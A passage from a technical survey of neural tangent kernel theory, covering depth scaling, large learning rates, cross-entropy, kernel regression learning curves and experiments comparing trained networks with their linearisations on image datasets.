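Dey and colleagues explain the choice with a simple block, F(h) = vuh, where h is a single number and u and v are trainable weights. For h to change by order 1 over all L blocks, each block must contribute order 1/L, which requires u and v to change by order Lᵃ⁻¹. The part of the block's change that is linear in the weight changes is then of order L⁻ᵃ × Lᵃ⁻¹ = 1/L, and the part that depends on their product is of order L⁻ᵃ × L²ᵃ⁻² = Lᵃ⁻². The ratio of the second part to the first is of order Lᵃ⁻¹. With a = 1/2, this ratio shrinks as 1/√L, so each block approaches its own linearisation as the network gets deeper, even if the width is scaled by μP. With a = 1, the ratio does not depend on depth.

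CompleteP also trained models more efficiently. For models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embedding layers, it used 11.8% less computation than μP at the best shape and 34.4% less in a model with 179 layers. The setting a = 1/2 did worse than μP at both shapes. This fits the idea that linearised blocks make poor use of depth, although CompleteP also has the advantage that its best learning rate stays the same as depth grows. The largest models had 1.9 billion parameters in total, and the largest in the study by Haas and colleagues had 1.4 billion, so neither study is strong evidence about how companies parametrise their largest models.

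Depth can also disturb the kernel. In a plain fully connected network of width n, each layer multiplies the size of the signal by a random factor that differs from 1 by order 1/√n. These deviations compound over L layers, giving a variance of order L/n. The initial kernel becomes independent of the seed only if L/n tends to zero, which the theorems ensure by fixing the depth. Dey and colleagues note that language models often keep their width at about 100 times their depth as they grow, so the ratio stays near 0.01 and growth does not bring them closer to the limit. But 0.01 is small, and these deviations compound differently in a transformer, so depth alone is a weak reason to expect a large departure from the linearisation.

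### Large learning rates

The linearisation theorem for ordinary gradient descent holds only below a threshold learning rate. Above it, a wide network can leave the lazy regime and still fit the data. Lewkowycz and co-workers obtained the main result in 2020 for two-layer linear networks with squared-error loss, and Haas and colleagues summarise it. If λ₀ is the largest curvature of the loss at the start of training, the loss falls steadily at learning rates below 2/λ₀, and training diverges above 4/λ₀. Between these rates, training shows what researchers call the catapult effect, in which the loss first rises while the curvature falls, then comes down once the curvature is low enough for the learning rate.

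The product network with its original factor of 1/√n shows how this happens. If the target is 0 and the learning rate is η, one step of gradient descent changes f and K as follows:

f → f (1 − ηK + η²f²/n)

K → K + (ηf²/n)(ηK − 4)

Suppose that ηK is between 2 and 4. While f is small, each step flips its sign and increases its magnitude. The last bracket in the second equation is negative, so K falls, slowly at first and then faster as f grows. Take n = 100, an initial output of 1, K = 2 and η = 1.5. The outputs over the first five steps are −1.98, 3.74, −5.88, 4.47 and 0.22, after which f decays to zero. K ends at about 0.15, whereas under gradient flow from the same starting point it would have ended at 1.99.

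K changes substantially only once f has reached order √n. Since f grows by at most a constant factor at each step, this takes a number of steps proportional to log n. An infinitely wide network therefore cannot reach this point in a fixed number of steps, which is consistent with Yang and Hu's theorem. But log n is small for any real network, and ordinary training runs are long enough for many such episodes. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* reports that engineers often train deep networks with learning rates near this threshold or briefly above it. The largest curvature then tends to hover around 2/η, a condition called the edge of stability. Such runs do not meet the conditions of the linearisation theorems, however wide the network is.

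### The loss

Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. With two classes, the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), where f is the network's output. A hard label for the first class sets the target probability to exactly 1, which no finite f can reach, so training keeps increasing f.

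Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that the approximation eventually fails in classification problems. At any finite width, the kernel at some point in training departs from its initial limit by at least an amount that does not shrink with width. If the kernel instead stayed close to that limit, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix would stay above some positive number, which would force the parameters to move infinitely far. But the kernel could not stay close to the limit while the parameters moved that far.

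The theorem is about training that never stops, and the departure from lazy training can be extremely slow. For the product network with the factor 1/√n, K² = 4 + 4f²/n under any loss, because the slope of the loss cancels when one rate is divided by the other. The kernel has therefore risen by 41% when f reaches √n. Under cross-entropy with a hard label, f increases at the rate K/(1 + eᶠ), so it grows only as the logarithm of the training time. At width 100, f takes about 8,200 units of time to reach 10, whereas under squared error the remaining error shrinks by a factor of e in half a unit or less. At width 10,000, f would take about 10⁴³ units to reach 100. A wide enough network can therefore still be lazy under cross-entropy in a training run of fixed length with small steps.

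Plenk and colleagues found two ways to make the approximation hold at all times. The first is to add a penalty proportional to the squared distance of the parameters from their starting values, which keeps them from moving infinitely far, even with hard labels. The theorem does not cover ordinary weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero instead. The second is to use softened labels that give every class a positive probability. In the product network, a label of 0.9 instead of 1 stops f at 2.2, and at width 100 the kernel rises by only 2.4%. With either method, the gap between the network and its linearisation is again of order 1/√n up to a power of log n. With softened labels, this applies to the predicted probabilities, because adding the same number to every class's output leaves those probabilities unchanged.

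Cross-entropy matters more when the learning rate is large, which is how Haas and colleagues explain the success of the standard parametrisation. Under squared error, the slope of the loss is the error itself, so too large an output causes too large a step, and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, the slope is the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which never exceeds 1. Haas and colleagues proved that learning rates between 1/n and 1/√n therefore make the outputs grow with width but leave the loss, the gradients and the hidden activities bounded. At 1/√n, all hidden layers except the first change by order 1 at any width, so the network learns features. Like Yang and Hu's theorem, this result covers SGD and a fixed number of steps.

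Their experiments support this. In fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide, trained by SGD, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n under cross-entropy and as 1/n under squared error, and the best learning rate usually scaled the same way. Learning rates for language models trained by SGD on cross-entropy also scaled as 1/√n. Most large models use a variant of Adam, for which the case against lazy training is even stronger. Because Adam rescales the gradients, a learning rate proportional to 1/n is enough for the hidden layers after the first to change by order 1.

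## Which solution a linearised network learns

Before training a linearised network with squared-error loss, one can write down the function it will learn. This is the second premise of the argument for predictability, and it follows from the error equation dr/dt = −K r because the linearised network's kernel K never changes.

Let X stand for the m training inputs, y for the list of their targets and f₀ for the initial function. K(X, X) is the m × m kernel matrix, and K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. With a constant kernel, the errors at time t are

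r(t) = e^(−K(X, X)t) r(0)

The output on x changes at the rate −K(x, X) r(t). Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output, provided that K(X, X) has no zero eigenvalue:

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The last bracket is the correction that each training output needs. The m weights in K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ determine how much of each correction carries over to x. If x is itself a training input, its own weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the function fits the data exactly. If training stops at time t, an extra factor of I − e^(−K(X, X)t) goes in front of the bracket, where I is the identity matrix.

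For example, suppose two training inputs have labels 1 and 0, the kernel matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the kernel between a test input and each training input is 1.5. The inverse matrix has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so both weights are 0.5. If the initial function is zero, the prediction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Now suppose the untrained network outputs 0.2 and −0.1 on the training inputs and 0.3 on the test input. Training has to raise the first output by 0.8 and the second by 0.1, so the prediction is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.75.

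The calculation can require a lot of computation. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and the work of solving the equations directly grows as the cube of the number of images. If the kernel comes from an actual network with ten outputs, one for each class, the matrix has 100 times as many entries. For their largest comparison, Lee and colleagues therefore trained the linearisation itself by gradient descent, which leads to the same function but requires a training run.

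### Why gradient descent reaches only one of the solutions

A network usually has far more parameters than training examples, so infinitely many parameter changes fit the data. A linearisation with three parameters is enough to show this. Let the gradients be (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) on the two training inputs and (1.5, 0, 0) on the test input. Their inner products are the kernel values of the example above. With a zero initial function, a parameter change fits the labels if its first two entries add up to 1 and its first and third add up to 0. Here are three changes that do so:

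| Parameter change | Length | Prediction on the test input |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1.41 | 1.5 |

Gradient descent reaches the first. Each step is a weighted sum of the training gradients, so the total change is also a weighted sum of them, and only one such sum fits the labels. Every other solution adds a nonzero multiple of (1, −1, −1), which is at right angles to both training gradients. Moving in that direction doesn't change the training outputs, so the loss gradient has no component along it. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding it also makes the parameter change longer. Gradient descent therefore fits the data with the smallest possible parameter change, whose squared length is (y − f₀(X))ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

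The same result holds for functions. The size of a change in the function can be measured by the length of the shortest parameter change that produces it. By this measure, training ends at the function closest to the initial one among all functions in the parameter tangent space that fit the data. Plenk and colleagues use the same distance to describe the endpoint for other losses, including cross-entropy under the conditions that keep training lazy. For these losses, the solution usually has to be found numerically.

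In the linearisation, each step of SGD is also a weighted sum of training gradients, so if SGD fits the data exactly, it ends at the same function whatever the order of the examples. This contradicts Wentworth's earlier view that SGD picks more or less at random among the tickets that fit. Gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, also ends at that function if it fits the data exactly. The result does not hold for Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately. In the three-parameter example, a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component would end near (1/2, 1/2, −1/2). This solution also fits both labels, but it is slightly longer and gives a different prediction.

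A modified form of Newton's method can reach the same solution as gradient descent in one step. Newton's method moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss, and for the linearised network the loss is exactly quadratic. With more parameters than examples, however, the minima form a flat region rather than a single point, so the ordinary Newton step is undefined. Taking the shortest step to that region gives the same parameter change as gradient descent. For the original network, this is the first step of the Gauss–Newton method, which ignores the network's second derivatives.

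If the toy network f(x) = θx + θ²x² is linearised at θ = 1 and trained to output 12 at x = 1, θ ends at 4.33. Linearising again at that value and retraining gives 3.18, and another repeat gives 3.005, approaching the true solution of 3. The tangent space hypothesis amounts to the claim that, for large networks, the first linearisation is accurate enough.

### One seed and many seeds

Write w for the list of weights K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹. The final output then splits into two parts:

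f(x) = w·y + (f₀(x) − w·f₀(X))

The first part depends on the labels. The second is what remains of the initial function after training removes the part that the kernel can predict from the initial outputs on the training inputs. In the two-point example, the first part is 0.5 and the second is 0.3 − 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.25.

At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every seed, and so are the weights w and the first part. Only the leftover differs. The initial outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a covariance C(x, x′) that depends on the architecture, so the trained outputs are also Gaussian, with

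mean = w·y

variance = C(x, x) − 2 w·C(X, x) + w·C(X, X)w

The variance is zero on the training inputs, where every seed fits the labels, but it can be large elsewhere. In the three-parameter example, the test input's kernel value with itself was 2.25. If C is half the kernel, as it is for a very wide two-layer network with an identity activation function, the standard deviation on the test input is 1.06 before training and 0.61 afterwards. The predictions of 95% of seeds therefore lie between about −0.7 and 1.7, a range more than twice as wide as the gap between the two labels.

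So a person who knows the seed can predict 0.75. Knowing only the architecture and the data gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.61, which is correct but little help in predicting any one network's output on this input. Averaging the outputs of many networks brings the result close to 0.5. Subtracting the initial function from the network's output removes the leftover, so at infinite width every seed learns the same function.

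Lee and colleagues tested the distribution by training 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs, measured on inputs along a line between two training examples, followed the formulas throughout training. Jacot and colleagues ran a smaller test, with ten seeds at each of two widths and four training points on a circle. Even at width 50, the spread of the learned functions was close to the theoretical one. Both data sets are small, and agreement between distributions does not show that the formula predicts each network individually.

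The kernel of a finite-width network also depends on the random seed. Lee and colleagues found that a network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. This is expected, because in their measurements the kernel's change during training was smaller than its initial difference from the infinite-width kernel. An exact prediction therefore requires the actual starting parameters, even for a fairly wide network.

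The distribution of learned functions across random seeds resembles the result of Bayesian inference, which updates a probability distribution over functions using the data, but the two generally differ unless training changes only the last layer.

### Learning by eigenvalue

The kernel matrix also determines the order in which the linearisation learns different patterns in the labels. In the two-point example, its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1, so the errors along them shrink as e^(−3t) and e^(−t). If the initial function is zero, training has to learn the full labels (1, 0), which are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The first part represents the average label and the second represents the difference between the labels, so training learns the average three times as fast as the difference.

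At time t, the three outputs are:

- First training input: 1 − ½e^(−3t) − ½e^(−t)
- Second training input: ½e^(−t) − ½e^(−3t)
- Test input: ½ − ½e^(−3t)

The second training output starts at its correct value of 0, rises to 0.19 as the network learns the average label, and then falls back to 0. At t = 1 the training outputs are still only 0.79 and 0.16, but the prediction on the test input is already 0.475, which is 95% of its final value, so stopping then would hardly change it. This prediction depends only on the average label because the test input is equally related to both training inputs.

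Fitting a pattern with a larger eigenvalue also requires a smaller parameter change. A pattern of length c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ contributes c²/λ to the squared length of the parameter change. In the example, the average contributes 1/6 and the difference 1/2, although both have the same length in the labels.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* illustrates this preference with a fit that uses Legendre polynomials, which include one polynomial of each degree. On inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the polynomial of degree 10 is typically about 4.6 times smaller than the constant, so it needs a coefficient about 4.6 times as large to have the same effect. The fit with the smallest coefficients therefore relies mostly on low degrees, and high degrees fit what remains, such as noise. This helps explain how a model with more parameters than examples can fit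 noisy labels exactly and still predict well.

The gaps between eigenvalues can be large in real data. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to an almost constant function, so the linearisation would learn the average output about 42 times as fast as the next pattern. They saw this difference in speed as a reason for early stopping, since the slowest patterns are often the noisiest.

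To describe learning from new samples of data, theorists replace the eigenvectors of one kernel matrix with eigenfunctions of the kernel. An eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ satisfies

average over x′ of K(x, x′) φ(x′) = λ φ(x)

where x′ comes from the data distribution. The eigenfunctions are uncorrelated with one another, and it is usual to scale them so that their mean square is 1. Spectral bias is the tendency to learn the parts of the target that lie along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first, in the sense that they take less training time and fewer examples.

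Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, applied this to inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with kernels that include those of fully connected networks. When d is large, learning happens in stages. After on the order of dᵏ examples, kernel regression has learned the polynomial parts of the target with degree below k, is still learning the part of degree k, and has learned nothing of higher degree. In 100 dimensions, the linear part takes roughly 100 examples, the quadratic part 10,000 and the cubic part a million.

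### Predicting the average test error

Bordelon and colleagues also calculated how much each eigenfunction contributes to the test error after training on a given number of examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, later derived an equivalent result in a simpler form. For each eigenfunction, with eigenvalue λᵢ, they define a learnability

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + s)

This is the fraction of that eigenfunction that regression recovers on average. The threshold s is the same for all eigenfunctions and takes whatever value makes the learnabilities add up to m, the number of examples. Let vᵢ be the coefficient of the i-th eigenfunction in the target, and let ε² be the variance of the noise in the labels. The expected squared error on a fresh example is then

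test error = m/(m − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²)

The second bracket contains the noise and the part of the target that regression fails to recover. The factor in front is always greater than 1 and measures overfitting. The formula assumes that the initial function is zero. If it isn't, regression has to learn the target minus the initial function, which usually increases the error.

Suppose a kernel has ten strong eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand weak ones with eigenvalue 0.001. With 50 noiseless examples, the threshold is about 0.024, and learnability is 0.98 for each strong eigenfunction and 0.04 for each weak one. The test error is 0.0007 if the target is a strong eigenfunction and 1.19 if it is a weak one, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero everywhere. With so few examples, a weak eigenfunction can look like a mixture of the others, and regression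 fits that mixture. With 500 examples, the error on a weak eigenfunction falls to 0.52.

The learnabilities always add up to m when regression fits the data exactly. Simon and colleagues proved this for any kernel and any complete set of uncorrelated functions of mean square 1, so a kernel that is better at some functions must be worse at others. They used the result to generalise a known limit on learning parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the number of bits d is odd, parity has the smallest eigenvalue of all the odd-order parity functions of d bits, for every fully connected network's kernel. For 31 bits, reducing the squared error to a quarter of its initial value takes at least 537 million examples, a quarter of all possible strings. Parity can be stated in one sentence, so spectral bias does not always favour functions that a person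 would call simple.

The formula for the test error is less firmly established than the law about the sum, because its derivation replaces the kernel's eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian variables that have the same variances. Simon and colleagues justify this approximation by experiment. They tested the formula on points on a circle, strings of bits, points on a sphere, and pairs of classes from two image datasets. Its predictions agreed well with the results of kernel regression and of trained networks of width 500.

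In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) used the theory to explain why some tasks need more data than others. With the tangent kernel of a two-layer network, as training data increased, the error in telling handwritten 0s from 1s fell faster than the error in telling 8s from 9s. The two tasks had very similar eigenvalues, but more of the 0-versus-1 target lay along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, a property they call task-model alignment. The predicted error curves closely matched the measured ones for both tasks.

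More data can also increase the error when the labels are noisy. Suppose a kernel has 100 eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues. With 50 examples, every learnability is 0.5, and the formula gives an error of half the target's mean square plus twice the noise variance. With 90 examples, the first term falls to a tenth of the target's mean square, but the second rises to ten times the noise variance. Canatar and colleagues found a peak of this kind in the error on real images with noisy labels, and showed that it came entirely from variation between training sets. A penalty on the size of the fitted function reduces the peak.

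A similar penalty can approximate early stopping. Simon and colleagues used it to explain why, as Nakkiran and co-workers observed, the test error of a network partway through training hardly depends on the size of its training set. Early in training, the limited time keeps the threshold s high, so extra examples make little difference. Once the network has fitted its data, the number of examples determines the threshold, and training for longer has little effect.

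### Predicting learning curves from data statistics

The formula requires the kernel's eigenfunctions and the target's coefficients. Researchers usually estimate these from a large labelled sample by building a kernel matrix and finding its eigenvectors. This does test the theory, but it needs much of the information that training would need and gives little idea of which properties of the data matter.

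Karkada and colleagues replaced the numerical step with an explicit approximation. It applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, which include the infinite-width kernels of fully connected networks. The data's covariance matrix defines a set of principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary. Let γᵢ be the variance along the i-th direction and zᵢ the input's coordinate in that direction, rescaled to have variance 1. The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates, such as z₁, z₁z₂ and (z₁² − 1)/√2. Each eigenvalue is a product of the corresponding variances and a coefficient that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree:

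eigenvalue of z₁z₂ = c₂γ₁γ₂

For example, suppose the variances are 0.1 and 0.001 and the coefficients for degrees 1 and 2 are both 1. The eigenvalues are then 0.1 for z₁, 0.01 for (z₁² − 1)/√2, 0.001 for z₂ and 0.0001 for z₁z₂. Regression would learn a quadratic function of z₁, the high-variance direction, before a linear function of z₂.

Karkada and colleagues proved in two cases that the approximation is exact in certain limits for Gaussian data. Real images are not Gaussian, but the predicted learning curves and the predicted number of examples needed to halve the error on polynomial targets both matched experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. For real labels, they still had to estimate the target's coefficients from labelled data, so the method can predict how well regression will do only if the target is known.

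They also looked for cases in which the approximation fails. It breaks down if the kernel's coefficients fall too slowly with degree. For some kernels, including that of ReLU networks, it gets worse when the data effectively vary in only a few directions. It was also less accurate on simpler data, worsening from CIFAR to SVHN, then to handwritten digits and then to tables of measurements. The theory does better on complex images because their coordinates are closer to Gaussian than those of simple ones.

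The predicted order of learning was also correct for some networks outside the lazy regime. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks that were learning features, each on a single polynomial target. Training time grew as one over the square root of the kernel eigenvalue, rather than one over the eigenvalue as in lazy training. The eigenvalues of a fixed kernel can therefore predict which of these targets takes longer to learn, even when a fixed kernel does not describe the training.

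### Far from the training data

All these predictions are of test error averaged over the training distribution, so rare inputs have almost no effect on them. If one input in a million is of an unusual kind and the network's output is wrong by 10 on all such inputs, they add only 0.0001 to the mean squared error.

The formula for the exact function also covers such inputs, but far from the data its output depends heavily on the kernel and the seed. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls towards zero as two inputs move apart, the weights w also go to zero, and the output returns to that of the initial function regardless of the labels.

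Other kernels extrapolate instead. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10, both before and after training. The two-layer network with an identity activation function has the same property. Multiplying the test input in the two-point example by 10 raises the prediction for the known seed to 7.5, the mean across seeds to 5 and the standard deviation across seeds to 6.1. Both training labels are between 0 and 1, and we can't judge from them whether an output of 7.5 is reasonable.

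The rules for nested and for merely balanced brackets show a similar gap. If they agree on every input the distribution can produce, they have the same coefficients vᵢ, so the theory of average error predicts the same test error for both. The exact formula's output on the string ")(" comes from the smallest parameter change that fits the training strings, which need not correspond to the rule the designer intended. Simon and colleagues suggest using their theory to construct such problems for safety research, in which one can calculate whether kernel regression learns the desired function or an undesirable but "simpler" one.

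## How closely trained networks have matched their linearisation in experiments

Most direct tests of premise 3, the claim that realistic networks stay near their linearisation, date from 2019 to 2022. Researchers trained networks from random initial weights and compared them with their linearisations or with infinite-width kernels. Nearly all of the networks classified small images. Very wide networks trained on few examples followed their linearisations closely, but standard architectures under ordinary training did not.

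### Four measures of closeness

The experiments measured four things:

- how far the parameters moved, relative to their initial length
- how much the tangent kernel changed
- how much the network's outputs differed from those of a linearisation trained from the same starting point
- how much the two differed in test accuracy

The argument for predictability holds only if the network's outputs agree with those of its linearisation. The other three measures give only indirect evidence of agreement, because a network can be close to its linearisation on one measure and far from it on another.

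Small parameter changes do not guarantee a constant kernel. If the output is sin θ and θ moves from 1,000 to 1,000 + π, θ changes by only 0.3%, but the slope changes sign. Conversely, if only the last layer of a network is trained, the output is exactly linear in the trained weights, so the kernel stays constant however far they move.

The kernel can also change without affecting the learned function. If it doubles for every pair of inputs, training runs twice as fast and ends in the same place. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, therefore compared kernel matrices using a distance that ignores their overall scale:

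distance = 1 − Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / (|K| |K′|)

Here |K| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The predictions can change a lot even when the distance is small. In the two-point example with a zero initial function, replacing the off-diagonal 1s in the kernel matrix with 0s gives a distance of 0.11, but the prediction on the test input rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Test accuracy depends only on which class gets the largest output. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% of them. But a gap in accuracy may only mean that the linearisation has not finished training, as with the lazy image classifiers of Chizat and colleagues.

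### Agreement on small data sets

The best evidence for premise 3 came from Lee and colleagues, who in 2019 trained networks with three hidden layers of width n on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the middle layers. The relative change is smaller in the middle layers because each has n² weights, with a norm of about n, while the distance they move stays of order 1.

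In one experiment, a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units learned to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs from 256 examples. Its outputs, loss and even individual weights stayed close to the values predicted by the linearised formulas throughout training.

Their largest test trained a wide residual network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. This is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Its width is the number of filters, or channels, in a layer, which here was 1,024. Lee and colleagues again reported strong agreement with the linearisation. However, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, pointed out that the real network seemed to have reached slightly less than 80% accuracy on its training data, and that a gap in test accuracy between the network and its linearisation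 seemed to open towards the end of training.

Training stopped early, which matters because networks that eventually learn features can look linear at first. Geiger and colleagues found that, outside the lazy regime, training stays nearly linear for a time proportional to α√n, where α is the output scale, and the kernel changes significantly only after that. A comparison that ends before the network has fitted its data may therefore miss most of the departure from linearity.

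The 2019 experiments also used learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearisation shrank with width but grew with the number of training examples, so close agreement on 256 images is weak evidence of close agreement when the same network is trained on 50,000.

Samarin and colleagues tracked the outputs of LeNet, a small convolutional network for recognising digits, and of its linearisation under ordinary training settings. Both had the same initial weights and the same sequence of examples. At LeNet's standard width, the outputs diverged immediately. They became more similar as the network got wider, but were still not close at five times the standard width.

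### Test accuracy on CIFAR-10

Comparing outputs directly requires training the linearisation of a particular network. Other studies instead compared the accuracy of real networks with that of the infinite-width kernel. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) gave the first efficient method for computing this kernel exactly for convolutional networks in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. They used it on CIFAR-10 and trained matching networks with 1,024 channels, without data augmentation or other common additions.

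Some of the architectures used global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer. With pooling and 11 layers, the kernel classified 77.4% of test images correctly and the network 82.9%. That kernel was the most accurate of those tested, and about 10 percentage points better than any earlier fixed kernel. With the same pooling but only three layers, the kernel was more accurate than the network, at 70.5% compared with 63.8%.

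Without pooling, the kernel was more accurate than the network at depths of up to six layers, but the network gained much more from depth. Its accuracy rose from 60% with three layers to 76% with 21, while the kernel's stayed between 64% and 66% at every depth.

These comparisons change two things at once, because the kernel is both linearised and infinitely wide. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, separated the two by also training linearisations of finite networks. Their basic setting suited the theory, with squared-error loss, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. With the 1/√n scaling, the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

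| Architecture | One network | Its linearisation | Infinite-width kernel | Average of 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 49% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61% | 56% | 67% | 71% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 81% | about 70% | 77% | 85% |

For the fully connected architecture, the linearisation was slightly more accurate than the network, and both were about ten points less accurate than the infinite-width kernel. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different seeds removed the gap, and so did averaging 64 linearisations. The gap therefore came mainly from random variation between seeds. For this architecture, the linear theory predicts the accuracy of an averaged network well.

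Convolutional networks with pooling do not match the kernel so closely: the average of 64 networks was eight percentage points more accurate. The linearised network reached 70% accuracy, but this figure is hard to interpret because after more than ten million training steps the network still fitted less than 90% of the training images. Pooling makes the ratio between the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues about a thousand times greater, which slows linearised training by a similar factor.

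Ordinary training methods widened the differences. A larger learning rate added one or two points for the fully connected networks and the networks with pooling. For the convolutional network without pooling, combining weight decay with early stopping raised accuracy from 61% to 76%, well above the kernel's 67%. Preprocessing the images to reduce correlations between pixels instead helped the kernel with pooling, raising its accuracy from 77% to 83%, within two points of a network trained on similarly processed images. The accuracy gap therefore depends on training methods and preprocessing as well as architecture.

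The learning rate can reverse the ranking of two architectures. *Is deeper better?* (2020) reports that the test error of wide networks approached that of their kernels as the learning rate fell. At small learning rates, a network of depth 7 did better than one of depth 1, but the shallow network did better when each used its best learning rate, so choosing between them by their kernels would have meant choosing the worse one.

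### The gaps of 0.5, 13 and 18 points

In online discussions of the hypothesis, people have cited accuracy gaps of 0.5% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These figures match the results of Samarin and colleagues. They are differences in percentage points, and they come from networks much wider than the standard versions:

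| Network and data | Width | Network | Linearisation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | standard | 99.2% | 93.2% | 6.0 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 60 times | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | standard | 62.5% | 42.3% | 20.2 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 60 times | 78.8% | 65.6% | 13.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet subset | standard | 53.8% | 35.2% | 18.6 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet subset | 4 times | 57.0% | 39.2% | 17.8 |

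AlexNet has about 60 million parameters at standard width and nearly a billion at four times that width, because the number grows as the square of the width. LeNet grows from about 60,000 parameters to roughly 200 million. Even at these sizes, only LeNet on MNIST came close to its linearisation in accuracy. The linearisation still made nearly twice as many errors, misclassifying 1.1% of the digits compared with the network's 0.6%.

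For the ImageNet subset, Samarin and colleagues chose ten classes of snake because they are hard to tell apart. They used only 500 test images, and each result came from a single run. The gap fell from 18.6 to 17.8 points, a difference of four images, which is not evidence that widening AlexNet brought it closer to its linearisation.

As in other studies, the linearisations also fitted their training data badly. At standard width, LeNet's linearisation fitted 43% of the CIFAR-10 training images. It could not have fitted them all, because it had only about 60,000 unknowns for 500,000 equations (50,000 images with ten outputs each). AlexNet's linearisation had 60 million unknowns for 130,000 equations but still fitted only 55% of its training images. Samarin and colleagues suspected that very small eigenvalues were the cause. Raising the linearisation's learning rate from 0.1 to 1 reduced AlexNet's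 gap at standard width from about 25 points to about 18. The gaps therefore reflect both the limits of the tangent space and the difficulty of training in it.

### How error falls with more data

Comparing methods at a single training set size can be misleading, because the method that does better with 1,000 examples may do worse with a million. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, instead measured how quickly test error falls as data is added. For many networks, test error is roughly proportional to m^(−β), where m is the number of training examples, so a larger β means that extra data helps more.

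Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They took care to give the linear theory a fair chance. They used the 1/√n scaling and squared-error loss, and trained the network and the kernels with the same optimiser at a learning rate below the theory's threshold. If the width had been infinite, all of the methods would have given the same result. For a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, the exponents were:

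| Method | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Network's own initial kernel | 0.185 | 42 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents, since halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. The relative gap between the methods widens as data is added. With a thousand times as much data, the ratio of the infinite-width kernel's error to the network's roughly doubles.

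The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the settings. Its exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. A learning rate ten times lower gave 0.262, and one three times higher gave 0.333. The network also stayed ahead when trained without momentum or early stopping, or with full gradient descent instead of SGD. Adding higher-order terms to the expansion around the starting point did not close the gap, so a small correction to the linearisation does not explain it.

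They then held the amount of data fixed and widened the network. With 4,000 examples, its test error first fell and then rose towards the infinite-width kernel's error. The rise was clearer on a second task, classifying digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even, where they used only 1,000 examples and could widen the network to 4,096 channels. The network seems to converge as the theorems predict, but in these experiments convergence increased its test error.

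Vyas and colleagues point out that nearly all networks in use are trained on far more examples than they have units in a layer, whereas the theorems require the opposite. Their evidence comes mainly from two-class image problems, and they do not claim that the exponents would be the same for every task and architecture.

### Predicting which tasks are hard

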